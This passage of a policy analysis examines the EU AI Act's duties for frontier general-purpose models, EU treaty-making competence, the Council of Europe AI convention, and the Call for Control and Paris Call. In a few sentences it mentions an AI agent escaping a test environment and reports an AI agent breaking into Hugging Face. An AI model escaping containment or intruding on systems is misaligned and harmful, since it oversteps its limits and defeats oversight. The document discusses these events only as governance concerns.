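If the Commission used the package to reopen the safety duties, and the legislators again took 250 days, the change would become law between December 2027 and March 2028. A promise that relies on the present duties until late 2027 therefore looks fairly safe. After that, the partner depends on political will. Article 112, which the Omnibus left unchanged, also requires the Commission to evaluate the AI Office by August 2028 and the whole Act by August 2029. Either review would be a natural occasion for amendments that tighten or loosen the rules.

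### Will the EU trade its rules away?

A pessimist can point out that companies asked for a pause, the Commission said no, and within months it proposed most of what they had asked for on high-risk systems. Companies may also learn from each delay that lobbying can serve them better than preparing. If they expect the EU to move the next deadline too, some will not be ready for it, and their lack of readiness will then be an argument for moving it.

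The other view is that the old deadline was unworkable. The lawyer Joerg Heidrich called the postponement inevitable because companies had practically no chance of meeting the original deadline, according to The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*. On this view, keeping it would have caused a year of confusion and patchy enforcement and discredited the whole Act, so postponing the part that could not work on time protected the rest.

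For the model rules, the second view has better support. The legislators spent eight months considering amendments to the Act and left the model duties unchanged, although they knew that companies had asked for a delay. The official reasons for delay also did not apply to these duties, since the code was ready and the Commission did not need national authorities.

This is only moderate evidence, however. While legislators were negotiating, the Commission could not yet fine model providers, so the rules had cost companies relatively little. The best-known developers, apart from Meta, had already signed at least the safety part of the code and had less reason to oppose the legal duties it is based on. Lobbying may well increase once the AI Office orders a company to do something expensive.

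Several events could show which view is right.

| Event | Sign that the EU is trading its rules away | Sign that the model rules are durable |
|---|---|---|
| Digital package, second quarter of 2027 | It weakens Articles 51 to 55 without a technical reason | It leaves them alone or makes them stricter |
| Deadline for older models, 2 August 2027 | The Commission proposes a later date just before it | The AI Office starts checking older models |
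| Start of the stand-alone high-risk rules, 2 December 2027 | The EU postpones them again although standards are ready | They start on time |
| A change to the 10^25 threshold | Some of the most capable models leave the tier | Only outdated models leave it |
| First serious case against an American developer | The Commission drops it during trade talks and gives no convincing reason | The Commission decides it on the evidence, despite tariff threats |

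The case against an American developer would be the most informative, because it is the only one in which keeping its rule would immediately hurt the EU. It may also be the hardest to observe, because the Commission can avoid a confrontation by never opening formal proceedings, and to outsiders this would look much like a dialogue in which the company had fixed everything.

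## Who can commit the EU, and by what procedure

The EU has already legislated on incident reports from model providers, which very likely gives it alone the power to conclude treaties on the subject. France, for example, probably has no right to offer Japan a treaty under which it would make its AI developers report serious incidents within 48 hours, even though it is home to Mistral AI and could watch the company closely.

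### How an internal law moves the power to sign

The rule comes from Case 22/70, a dispute over driving and rest times for lorry drivers. In 1969 the European Community, a forerunner of the EU, adopted a regulation on these times. Its six member states were also negotiating a wider European agreement on the same subject, known as ERTA, and in March 1970 they agreed in the Council to conclude it themselves. The Commission sued the Council, and in 1971 the Court of Justice held that once the Community has adopted common rules, member states may no longer take on obligations towards other countries that affect those rules, whether they act separately or together. The Commission still lost, because most of the negotiating had happened before the regulation and a change of negotiator could have endangered the agreement.

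The rule is meant to keep member states' treaties from conflicting with later EU law. If France promised Japan a 48-hour deadline and the EU later set a single deadline of five days, France would have to break either the treaty or EU law. This would make it hard for the EU to change its own rules without putting a member state in breach of a treaty.

Article 216 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) lists the cases in which the EU can conclude an international agreement, including when the agreement is likely to affect common rules. Article 3(2) makes the EU's competence exclusive in so far as the agreement "may affect common rules or alter their scope". Where competence is exclusive, only the EU, not its member states, may conclude the agreement.

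In Case C-114/12, the Court annulled in 2014 a decision by the Council of the EU to have the EU and the member states jointly negotiate a Council of Europe convention on broadcasters' rights. It held that the EU can have exclusive competence even if the agreement and EU rules do not fully coincide, as long as EU rules already cover the area to a large extent. It also held that a treaty can affect EU rules without contradicting them. Claiming exclusivity still requires a detailed comparison of the agreement with EU law, because the EU has only the powers that its treaties give it.

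France could try to rely on one exception. In Opinion 2/91, on a convention about chemicals at work, the Court accepted that member states keep some treaty power where both the EU rules and the agreement set only minimum standards, because a stricter national standard then leaves the EU rules intact. This argument is hard to apply to the AI Act. The Council of the European Union describes the Act's rules for AI systems as generally based on full harmonisation, which normally prevents member states from adding stricter rules. Article 1 also describes the rules on placing general-purpose models on the market as harmonised.

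### Applying the rule to Articles 51 to 55

For agreements on frontier AI, the test gives roughly these results.

| What the agreement would require | Overlap with EU rules | Probable parties on the European side |
|---|---|---|
| Providers assess systemic risks and report serious incidents | Almost complete | The EU alone |
| A 48-hour deadline for every incident report | Same subject, stricter rule | The EU alone, which would also have to change its own rules |
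| A licence before any large training run | Partial, since the Act has no licence and mainly concerns models on the market | Uncertain |
| Limits on exports of advanced chips | Covered by EU trade and export-control law, not by the AI Act | The EU, possibly with the member states, which issue the export licences |
| Limits on military AI, or sharing of intelligence | Almost none | The member states, possibly with the EU |

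The first row is the safest, although no court has ruled on it. When the Council concluded the Council of Europe's AI convention, it compared the convention with the Act's rules on AI systems and did not mention Articles 51 to 55. It also wrote that the division of powers for any future AI agreement should depend on that agreement's features. Still, the case for exclusivity looks at least as strong for models as for systems, because Articles 51 to 55 set out in detail which models count and what their providers must do, and leave national legislatures almost nothing to decide.

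The licence is harder to classify because an agreement that controlled training itself would reach models that the Act does not cover, such as one that a company never releases. The Commission could argue that the Act already covers the wider area of frontier-model safety to a large extent, and a member state could reply that the legislators deliberately left out research and development. If the member state won, the EU might still be able to conclude the agreement under a shared competence. The Council would then make a political choice about whether the EU should act alone or together with the member states.

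### Security brings the member states back

Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union (TEU) makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. An agreement that covered military AI, or required intelligence services to share what they know about foreign models, would therefore probably need the member states as parties. The AI Act could not give the EU the power to conclude such an agreement alone, because it excludes purely military and national security uses.

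An agreement does not become a national security matter just because it covers a dangerous capability. The Act already requires providers to check whether commercial models could help someone build a biological weapon, and the EU could presumably commit internationally to keeping that requirement. An agreement that also covered classified test results from a national security agency would involve national security.

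In a mixed agreement, both the EU and its member states become parties. The EU follows its own procedure, and each member state ratifies under its own constitution, usually with a vote in parliament. If all 27 must ratify, a single parliament can delay the agreement for years.

The EU's agreements with Singapore offer close to a controlled comparison of agreements the EU can conclude alone and those that also need every member state. They were negotiated as one agreement on trade and investment, but in 2017 the Court held in Opinion 2/15 that the EU could not conclude all of it alone. The EU therefore split the text, and both agreements were signed on 19 October 2018. The trade agreement, which the EU could conclude alone, entered into force 13 months later. The investment agreement needed every member state as well, and by 2025, more than six years after signature, it was still not in force.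 Negotiators could split an AI agreement in the same way, with release tests in one text and military AI in another. The text on release tests would no longer have to wait for the one on military AI, but a partner that cared mainly about military AI would lose its leverage.

Some conventions avoid the problem by entering into force once a fixed number of parties have ratified them. The convention creating a claims commission for war damage in Ukraine needs 25 ratifications, and nine states and the EU had ratified it by 15 September 2026, according to the Ukrainian news site European Pravda (2026). Member states can also sign such a convention at different times. When the Council of Europe opened a protocol on confiscating criminal assets in October 2026, the EU signed on the first day, but of its member states only Greece, Hungary and Luxembourg did so, according to UA.News' *Monaco has signed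 the Council of Europe Protocol* (2026).

The European Parliament seems to want the slower kind of agreement. In November 2026 it voted 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions, for a resolution calling for an international agreement "modelled on nuclear non-proliferation" on technologies with consequences for global security. The resolution is mostly about AI in public administration and EU democracy (The Brussels Times, *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*), so the vote is weak evidence of how members would treat a treaty. Such a treaty would almost certainly be mixed, so it would still have to go through the 27 national procedures even if Parliament supported it.

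### Article 218, step by step

If the EU can act alone, it follows Article 218 TFEU.

1. **Mandate.** The Commission recommends that the EU open negotiations. The Council authorises them and names the negotiator, which is normally the Commission. It can attach instructions and appoint a committee of member state officials whom the negotiator must consult.
2. **Negotiation.** The Commission negotiates the text and must keep Parliament informed at every stage.
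3. **Signature.** The Council authorises someone to sign. It can also let the EU apply the agreement provisionally before it enters into force.
4. **Consent.** For several kinds of agreement, including any in a field where Parliament and the Council normally legislate together, Parliament must consent. It can approve or reject the agreement but cannot amend it.
5. **Conclusion.** The Council adopts a decision to conclude the agreement, and the EU then formally notifies the other parties that it consents to be bound.

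The Council would decide on an agreement based on the AI Act by qualified majority, which means at least 15 of the 27 member states representing at least 65% of the EU's population. No single government could veto the agreement. Agreements that mainly concern foreign and security policy need unanimity.

Before the EU concludes an agreement, a member state, Parliament, the Council or the Commission can also ask the Court of Justice whether it is compatible with the EU treaties. If the Court finds that it is not, the EU cannot go ahead unless the parties change the agreement or the member states change the treaties. Parliament used this option in 2014 for an agreement with Canada on air passengers' data, and in July 2017 the Court found that the EU could not conclude the agreement as it stood. An agreement to share confidential information about AI models could meet similar objections if it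 lacked adequate safeguards for personal data.

### Who may sign a mere pledge

Article 218 covers only binding agreements, but the Commission still cannot sign a political commitment on its own. The Court held in Case C-660/13 that the Commission's role in representing the EU abroad in most matters does not give it that power.

In 2013 the Commission signed an addendum to a non-binding memorandum with Switzerland, extending a Swiss financial contribution to Croatia. The Council had authorised the talks, and the Commission argued that it could sign because the result matched what the Council wanted. In 2016 the Court annulled the Commission's decision. Even though the addendum was not binding, the Commission needed the Council to approve the final text before signing, because judging whether that text serves the EU's interests is policy-making, which Article 16 TEU assigns to the Council.

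When the Commission's president endorses a declaration on frontier AI, as von der Leyen did in September 2026, a partner should find out whether the Council had already approved the text. Without that approval, the declaration may still show how the Commission intends to use its own powers, but it is much weaker evidence of what the member states will support.

In 1991 the Commission signed a binding agreement with the United States on cooperation between competition authorities. It argued that its power to enforce EU competition law also entitled it to conclude the agreement. The Court disagreed in Case C-327/91, because a power to enforce rules inside the EU does not change who may conclude treaties. By the same logic, the Commission's exclusive power to supervise model providers, which it exercises through the AI Office, would not let it bind the EU to send test results to the British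 or Japanese government.

It is less clear whether arrangements between authorities, such as the one with Singapore on AI safety, need the approval of member states' governments. Commission officials can presumably compare test methods with foreign colleagues without it. But an arrangement that committed the AI Office to accept foreign evaluations would involve a policy choice, and the judgment in C-660/13 does not define exactly where technical cooperation ends.

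### The AI convention as a test run

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention is the only AI treaty the EU has taken through the whole procedure. Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the Commission, signed it in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Eunews reported that von der Leyen wrote that day, "The European Artificial Intelligence Act goes global".

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) applied the overlap test, citing C-114/12 among other cases. It compared whom the convention and the Act cover, which activities they exclude and what they require, and concluded that the EU had exclusive competence. The Commission also had to choose a legal basis for the decision according to the convention's main purpose. Although the convention concerns human rights and democracy, the Commission chose Article 114 TFEU, the power to harmonise rules for the internal market,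 because this is the primary basis of the AI Act. That choice required Parliament's consent and allowed the Council to decide by qualified majority.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 November 2022 | The Council authorises negotiations |
| 17 May 2024 | The Council of Europe adopts the text |
| 28 August 2024 | The Council of the EU authorises signature |
| 5 September 2024 | The EU signs |
| 3 June 2025 | The Commission proposes conclusion |
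| 11 March 2026 | Parliament consents |
| 21 April 2026 | The Council concludes the convention |
| 15 May 2026 | The EU ratifies in Chișinău |

The procedure took almost three and a half years from mandate to ratification, although there was little opposition. Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2026). The Commission made its proposal nine months after the signature, a wait that Article 218 does not require. The Council then prepared a draft within seven weeks, and Parliament voted almost eight months later. At the same pace, a government that opened talks with the EU in early 2027 would see ratification in mid-2030, though an urgent agreement could move much faster.

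There were no reports of a second ratification by early December 2026, so the convention was still not in force. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member.

Exclusive competence lets the EU commit itself without waiting for 27 national parliaments, but it makes this condition harder to meet. None of the EU's 27 member states has signed, because only the EU itself may join. The three ratifications therefore have to come from the other 19 of the Council of Europe's 46 members. According to the Dutch Treaty Database, 15 of those 19 have signed. Even if enough signatories had ratified on 15 December 2026, the convention would not have entered into force until 1 April 2027, because it takes effect on the first day of the month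 after a three-month waiting period.

Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article based on an essay by the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, suggests why governments hesitate. By signing, they already get credit for supporting the first binding AI treaty, and they only have to avoid defeating its purpose. Once the convention is in force, a Conference of the Parties will interpret it and monitor how the parties apply it, which could narrow governments' freedom to regulate.

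The EU wants 27 votes at that conference, one for each member state, because a single vote would give it no more weight than San Marino. The parties must adopt the voting rules by consensus, so any of them could block this. If one does, the Council of the European Union expects the Commission to propose that the member states join as well. The Council also insists on a say in every position the Commission takes at the conference, and each member state may send a representative with the EU's delegation. A partner that negotiates with the EU alone should still expect 27 governments to follow the talks closely.

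### How little it asks about frontier models

The convention covers AI systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It does not mention general-purpose models, set a computation threshold or require protection of model parameters against theft. Article 16 requires parties to adopt measures to identify and reduce risks, including, "where appropriate", tests before a system's first use. Article 1 lets parties adjust their measures to the severity and probability of harm (Council of Europe, 2024).

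Each party can choose whether to apply the convention's obligations to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". The EU declared that it would apply the obligations through the AI Act. Norway also chose to apply them, while Ukraine chose other measures. A country with many frontier developers could ratify the convention and make the same choice as Ukraine, and ratification might then have very little effect on its companies.

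The convention also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, so it would usually not cover an unreleased model. It does not cover national defence, and parties do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security.

Within two years of joining, each party must report to the conference on what it has done to implement the convention. In its first report, the EU could describe how the AI Office supervises frontier models, but the convention does not require it to share a model's test results or warn other parties about an incident.

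## Which international promises existing EU law could back

The Council of Europe convention contains so few requirements for frontier models that a partner worried about them would need a further agreement. The table compares the AI Act and the code of practice with eight promises that such an agreement might contain.

| Promise | What backs it today | What is missing | What would close the gap |
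|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before release | Article 55(1)(a) and (b) | An explicit date, and risks that exist only outside the EU | Guidance on the date, a new law for the rest |
| Independent evaluation | The code, and Article 92 for tests by the Commission | A duty on every provider | A revised code for signatories, a new law for everyone |
| Incident reporting | Article 55(1)(c) | Fixed deadlines for every provider, and near misses | A revised code for signatories, a new law for everyone |
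| Sharing reports with other governments | Article 78(5) | A duty to share | A confidentiality arrangement with each partner, or the agreement itself |
| Common thresholds | Article 51 | A common limit on how dangerous a released model may be | A delegated act for the systemic-risk tier, a revised code or new law for the limit |
| Shutdown mechanisms | Article 55(1)(b), and Article 93 for withdrawal from the market | An express duty to build them | A revised code for signatories, a new law for everyone |
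| Inspection of developers | Articles 91 and 92 | Visits to premises | A new law, and the host country's agreement for laboratories abroad |
| Limits on the pace of development | Almost nothing | Any power over training as such | A new law |

The changes in the last column differ in speed and reach. The Commission can issue guidance by itself, but guidance only explains existing duties. A revised code reaches only the companies that sign it. A delegated act can change the thresholds and benchmarks for the systemic-risk tier, but not the duties in Article 55. An amending law could do all of this, and the last one took about eight months.

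### Testing before release

The EU can most easily promise that developers will assess risks before release. Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to test them with state-of-the-art protocols and tools, and to assess risks that may come from a model's development as well as its use. A company that waited until after release would be in breach from its first day on the market, even though the article does not contain the words "before release". The Commission could remove any doubt about timing in guidance.

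For partners, the phrase "at Union level" in the same article is a bigger limitation. Providers have to assess systemic risks to the EU, so strictly speaking they need not look for dangers that exist only elsewhere. This hardly matters for biological weapons or cyber-attacks, because a model that makes them easier in Nairobi also makes them easier in Paris. It matters more for manipulation, because a provider could test whether its model sways voters in German and French, find little risk, and never test it in Swahili. The Kenyan government would need a promise that goes beyond Article 55.

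Independent evaluation has weaker backing, because Article 55 doesn't say who has to carry out the tests. The code of practice does, but only for signatories and with two exceptions. The Commission can also use outside experts for its own evaluations, and it seems to have started hiring them. Segerie's *CV* (2026) lists a role as official evaluator for the AI Office from 2026 to 2028, in a contract on harmful manipulation. The EU could therefore promise that outsiders will test some models on its market, but not that they will test every model before release.

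A harmonised standard could narrow this gap without a new law. European standards bodies write such standards at the Commission's request, and *Article 55* gives a provider that follows one a presumption that it meets the duties the standard covers. The code creates no such presumption, so a standard would have more legal weight. If several governments agreed on a standard for independent tests of cyber capabilities and the European bodies adopted it, a developer could use one procedure for all these markets. Independent testing would then be the convenient choice, but it would not be compulsory, because a developer could still defend its own method to the Commission.

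The law's incident reporting rules cover actual harm better than near misses. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test environment and staff stop it before it reaches anyone else's systems. The escape may be the best early warning other governments could get, but it caused none of the harms that define a serious incident in the Act. A revised code of practice could ask signatories to report such near misses.

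### Thresholds and limits

International proposals use "threshold" to mean either the point at which authorities start to supervise a model or a limit on how dangerous a released model may be. EU law has the first kind, currently set at 10^25 FLOP. If the parties to an international agreement chose 10^26 FLOP, or a score on a particular cyber test, the Commission could change the threshold or add the benchmark by delegated act. It would have to show that technical progress made the change necessary, because diplomatic convenience alone is not a ground for a delegated act.

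Other governments could use the Commission's public list to learn that a model has entered the tier. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* notes that the Commission has to keep this list up to date. But the list may omit a model above 10^25 FLOP if its provider successfully contests the presumption that it belongs in the tier. Governments that wanted to meet whenever any model passed a fixed figure would therefore need a separate alert.

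EU law sets no common limit on how dangerous a model may be, and a delegated act could not create one, because such acts can only change which models belong in the systemic-risk tier. A revised code of practice could include a limit, such as a commitment never to release a model that can guide a novice through growing a pathogen. But a company that disliked the limit could withdraw its signature and argue that its own limit was adequate under Article 55.

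### Shutdown, inspection and pace

Chapter V requires providers to mitigate systemic risks, which include loss of control. It does not expressly require them to be able to switch their models off, but a provider that could not do so would struggle to show that it had mitigated the risk of losing control. Article 14, as adopted in 2024, explicitly requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system can interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. A revised code could set a comparable requirement for signatories' models fairly quickly.

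The Commission's power to withdraw a model under Article 93 covers only the EU market, so it would offer little to a partner that wants an emergency stop for a model already out of control.

Existing EU law supports inspection better, at least when it is done remotely. The Commission can demand documents and very deep access to a model, which is enough to test most claims about what the model can do. These powers are not enough to count the chips in a data centre or check whether a test environment is cut off from the internet. The AI Office can enter business premises only when it supervises AI systems, and only in the EU. International inspectors would need a new legal basis to visit Mistral AI in Paris and American consent to visit a laboratory in San Francisco.

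A promise to limit the pace of development would have almost no basis in existing EU law. The Act excludes research and development before a model goes on the market, and no provision lets the Commission cap the size of a training run or impose a pause between models. Under the code, signatories must stop developing a model if its risk is unacceptable, but each company applies its own criteria. The Commission can keep a dangerous model off the EU market, which makes a race less profitable, but a developer may carry on if it expects enough customers elsewhere or wants the model for its own research.

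### What the AI Office may tell other governments

Article 78 requires the AI Office to keep everything that providers submit under Article 55 confidential, including trade secrets. Recital 167 also lists intellectual property, national security, and the integrity of criminal and administrative proceedings among the interests to be protected. An incident report could easily involve several of these at once.

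There is a way to share such material abroad. In the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78*, paragraph 5 lets the Commission and the member states exchange confidential information with other countries under four conditions:

- The exchange is necessary.
- It complies with the relevant provisions of international and trade agreements.
- The recipient is a regulatory authority.
- An arrangement with that authority guarantees an adequate level of confidentiality.

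OpenAI notified the EU when an AI agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. If the British government had asked for a copy of the report, the condition that the recipient be a regulatory authority could have been a problem. The UK's AI Security Institute would probably make the best use of the report, but it may not count as a regulatory authority because it has no power to compel or fine developers. The UK could name a regulator to receive such reports and let it consult the institute, if the confidentiality arrangement allowed that.

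Article 78(5) does not list the countries that have a confidentiality arrangement, so a partner should ask the Commission whether one covers its own regulator. A general cooperation document may not be enough, because the arrangement needs to guarantee explicitly that the recipient will protect confidential material. The EU's arrangement with Singapore, for example, provides for exchange of information, but that could mean comparing test methods, which officials can do without seeing any company's secrets.

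Under paragraph 5, the Commission "may" share information with foreign regulators but does not have to, even with an arrangement in place. This discretion is a bigger problem for them than the Act's treatment of confidentiality. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticises the Act for not distinguishing public disclosure, which can expose trade secrets to competitors, from confidential disclosure to authorities with strict duties of secrecy, but paragraph 5 does make that distinction for foreign regulators.

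The Commission could avoid much of this difficulty by sending warnings without confidential details. Under Article 78(4), the main confidentiality rules do not affect existing rights and obligations to exchange information and issue warnings, including in cross-border cooperation. It is unclear whether this extends to countries outside the EU. But a warning that AI agents are exploiting a certain flaw in hospital software, with advice on how to fix it, need not contain anything confidential. It could reach other governments within hours, and would help a hospital in Toronto more than the developer's full report two weeks later.

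Providers can also agree to let the Commission share their reports, and a revised code could ask signatories to agree in advance to exchanges with named authorities. But their consent would cover only their own secrets. A report on an attack might also describe weaknesses in the victim's network, and the victim would have good reason to object to sharing it.

### The Call for Control

Von der Leyen and leaders of 20 countries had endorsed the Call for Control by 21 September 2026, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Eight of the countries are EU member states, including Germany and Spain but not France. Leaders of other countries could still endorse it. The Call makes three requests, each to a different group.

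It asks companies to develop transparent safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, with enough access for the evaluators. A company cannot make tests mandatory for its competitors, so this request ultimately depends on legislatures. The EU has already made testing mandatory, but it relies on a voluntary code for independent evaluation. Von der Leyen's endorsement would be worth more if the Commission also proposed to make such evaluation compulsory.

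Governments and regional organisations are asked to coordinate common standards and strengthen transparency, including through "shared reporting of serious safety incidents". The EU is one such organisation and already collects these reports, so it needs confidentiality arrangements with its partners much more than a new law. The same request includes access to expertise and trusted evaluation for countries in all regions. The main obstacle to providing this is capacity, since the AI Office is still building the facilities to test models for its own purposes.

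The request about a possible international institution is addressed to UN member states, and the EU is not one of them. The institution would set standards, help verify compliance and convene governments when a model crosses a capability threshold. Because the request is only to "explore" the idea, the EU's 27 members can do so without any change in the law. Joining the institution could require one. For instance, if the institution verified what developers do during training, it would need powers that the AI Act does not provide.

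### The Paris Call

Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call on 9 November 2026. Official lists of the signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain), ten companies and four civil society organisations. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and omits one company, Sakana AI.

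The shorter list of countries is probably right. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, which appeared after the Dutch list, also counted six countries. The nine countries on the Dutch list are France and the eight countries whose leaders took part, so someone may have copied the list of participants by mistake. More governments may have signed since, because the declaration remained open.

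No EU institution appears on either list. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) cites a statement from the French presidency that names representatives of the UN and the OECD among the participants, but nobody from the EU. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), an Emirati newspaper report, states that the list of participants included no official EU representatives. About 50 people took part and the reports name only some of them, so an EU official may have attended, but an EU signature is much less likely to have gone unnoticed.

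The absence matters because in three of the six countries, France, Finland and the Netherlands, the Commission supervises providers of general-purpose models. The signatories commit to strict compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have set or recognised, and the Commission is not a national authority. Everyone involved would presumably read the phrase to include the Commission, but if it had helped draft the text, the wording would probably have covered it explicitly.

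The Paris Call goes further than EU law in some respects. Developers commit to mechanisms that can shut down models under their control, "including during training and internal use", when the AI Act often does not apply. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. Under the code of practice, companies publish summaries only when necessary to deal with systemic risks. The EU could add both commitments to a revised code.

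Elsewhere the wording is weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices, so a company that gives evaluators little access today could argue that it need not give them more. The signatories recognise the value of sharing timely information about serious incidents and "precursor signals", which would include some near misses, but they promise only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Governments also recognise that the law should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders. The AI Act provides for fines but does not settle who compensates the victims.

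The copies of the declaration differ on verification. The version in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch copy list it among the areas where participants agreed that results are urgent, but the Canadian copy leaves it out. The difference may be a drafting error. None of the commitments that follow sets up a procedure for checking whether signatories comply.

CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, complained that the declaration has no means of enforcement, and Stanciuc points out that it contains no shared risk limits. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the French presidency's statement did not mention a timetable or sanctions either. CeSIA's *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* had already called for an agency, modelled on the one for nuclear energy, to set common red lines and verify compliance with them, because CeSIA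 expects companies and governments to abandon, circumvent or ignore voluntary principles. Segerie, the evaluator mentioned above, is CeSIA's director, so the centre is not a detached observer of EU policy.

The complaint is fair for the declaration as a whole but less so for the parts that overlap with EU law. Seven of the ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, have also signed the EU's code of practice. If one of them concealed a serious incident involving a systemic-risk model, the Commission could fine it under the AI Act, whatever the Paris Call says. The promise on shutdown during training has no such legal support. The declaration also adds few developers that had not already accepted more detailed commitments in the EU. Google signed the code but not the Paris Call, and Meta has signed neither.

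France, Finland and the Netherlands could do some of the sharing themselves. Article 55 requires providers to send incident information to national authorities where appropriate, and Article 78(5) lets member states exchange confidential information under their own arrangements. But if each of the three used a different arrangement, Canada might receive the same report three times, or not at all because each expected another to send it. At an informal summit in Dublin four days after the Paris meeting, Estonia and Finland argued for a common EU mechanism to respond to serious AI incidents, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA* (2026). No major decision was due there.

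### A worked clause

Suppose a partner proposes this treaty clause: "Parties shall require independent evaluation before release and share serious-incident reports within five days." It sounds close to what the EU already does.

| Test | Independent evaluation before release | Sharing incident reports within five days |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Systemic-risk models on the EU market | Serious incidents involving the same models |
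| Enforceability | Weak, because the Act does not require it of every provider | Good for reports to the AI Office, but sharing them abroad is optional |
| Stability | Depends on a code that can change without a vote in Parliament | Depends on the Act, which only a new law can change |
| Signing authority | Probably the EU alone | Probably the EU alone |

The clause does not specify which models it covers. Read literally, it would require an outside evaluation of every model, even spam filters, so the EU would have to limit it to something like its systemic-risk tier. That limit would exclude specialised biological models such as ESM3 and models that a developer sells only outside Europe.

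"Release" also needs a definition. The EU's concept of placing a model on the market covers some internal use, whereas most people take "release" to mean a public launch. In a set of answers from 2024, the European Commission treated systemic-risk models as ineligible for the exception for purely internal processes. The EU might therefore require an assessment of a model that has not been publicly launched when its partner would not.

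The AI Act may not be enough to back a treaty promise to "require" independent evaluation of systemic-risk models. Suppose Meta releases such a model in the EU after its own staff test it thoroughly, and gives no outsider access. Because Meta has not signed the code of practice, it can argue that its tests satisfy Article 55. If the Commission accepts the argument, Meta has complied with EU law, but the EU has broken the treaty because it did not require independent evaluation. The Commission could test the model itself under Article 92, but to rely on that power for every release, it would need grounds for an evaluation each time and enough staff to finish before the launch. A new law making independent evaluation compulsory would be simpler.

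Whether the Commission can meet the five-day deadline depends on when the five days start. If they start when the provider learns of the incident, even the code's deadlines are too slow. The Commission would have three days to forward a report on a disrupted power grid and no time to forward one on stolen model parameters. A report on a death could reach the AI Office five days after the treaty deadline. If the five days start when the office receives a report, the Commission can meet the deadline with a duty officer and a list of contacts.

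The treaty could also solve most of the confidentiality problem. Article 216 TFEU makes agreements that the EU concludes binding on its institutions, so the clause would make sharing a duty for the Commission rather than an option. Another article in the new treaty could contain the confidentiality guarantee and name the authority that receives reports in each country. The treaty can't fix the part on evaluation this way, because an agreement between governments would not normally impose duties on Meta until the EU passed a law to implement it.

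**Stability.** Article 55 looks fairly stable until late 2027. That is long enough for a political commitment that starts immediately, but the EU might not ratify a treaty before 2030. Once in force, a treaty would make Article 55's duties more stable, because the EU could not repeal them without breaching the treaty or withdrawing from it.

The EU would have to follow the full Article 218 procedure to agree to a binding clause. To sign a political declaration with the same wording, the Commission would need only the Council's approval of the final text.

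The EU could keep a more careful version without changing the AI Act:

> Parties shall require developers to evaluate the most capable general-purpose models for systemic risks before placing them on the market, and to report serious incidents without undue delay. Parties shall encourage independent evaluation. Each party shall warn the others of a serious incident within five days of receiving a report, and share the report with their regulatory authorities where necessary and where a confidentiality arrangement allows.

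The new wording omits compulsory independent evaluation, which may be the part the partner cares about most. If the partner insists on it, the Commission could promise to propose the necessary law by a fixed date. The Commission can keep that promise by itself, but it cannot guarantee that Parliament and the Council will pass the law.

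## Whether other governments would agree

A clause on risk assessments and incident warnings achieves nothing if only the EU signs it. Any other government will ask what it would gain by signing that EU law doesn't already give it. That depends on whether developers follow EU rules for the models they sell everywhere or keep a separate model for Europe.

### When companies follow EU rules everywhere

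Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this spread of EU rules in a 2012 article, *The Brussels Effect*, and a 2020 book with the same title. It has two forms. Companies may change their products worldwide to meet an EU rule. Foreign governments may then pass similar laws, often because companies that already comply want their domestic competitors to bear the same costs. Bradford expects companies to apply an EU rule worldwide under five conditions:

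- The EU market is too large for them to give up.
- The EU has the expertise and powers to enforce the rule.
- The rule is stricter than those elsewhere.
- Companies can't escape it by moving, because it depends on where the customers are.
- A separate version for Europe is impossible or too expensive.

The AI Act clearly meets the fourth condition, since it applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market. Whether it meets the second is less certain, because the AI Office is still hiring. Beyond Bradford's list, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) adds that critics question whether the EU can match its regulatory power with technological leadership, since Europe's AI industry is small and short of finance.

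Siegmann and Anderljung applied the theory to AI in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They expected at least part of the planned AI Act to spread, especially the rules for high-risk systems made by large American companies. The Commission's proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models at the time, so their forecast does not transfer directly, but their reasoning about costs does. In simplified form, a company sells one version everywhere if

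cost of a separate EU version > cost of following the EU rule elsewhere.

Suppose a safeguard makes a model sometimes refuse harmless requests, and this loses the developer €30 million a year in sales outside the EU. If a separate EU model would cost €100 million a year to train, test and maintain, the developer will keep the safeguard everywhere. If the developer can switch the safeguard by user location for €2 million, it may well keep the safeguard only for users in the EU. If following the rule costs more than the developer earns in the EU, it will leave the EU market.

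The result therefore differs from duty to duty, even for a single model.

| Duty for systemic-risk models | Cheapest way to comply | What people outside the EU get |
|---|---|---|
| Test for dangerous capabilities | Test the model once | A tested model, if the developer sells the same one everywhere |
| Reduce risks by training the model to refuse | Train one model for all markets | The same refusals |
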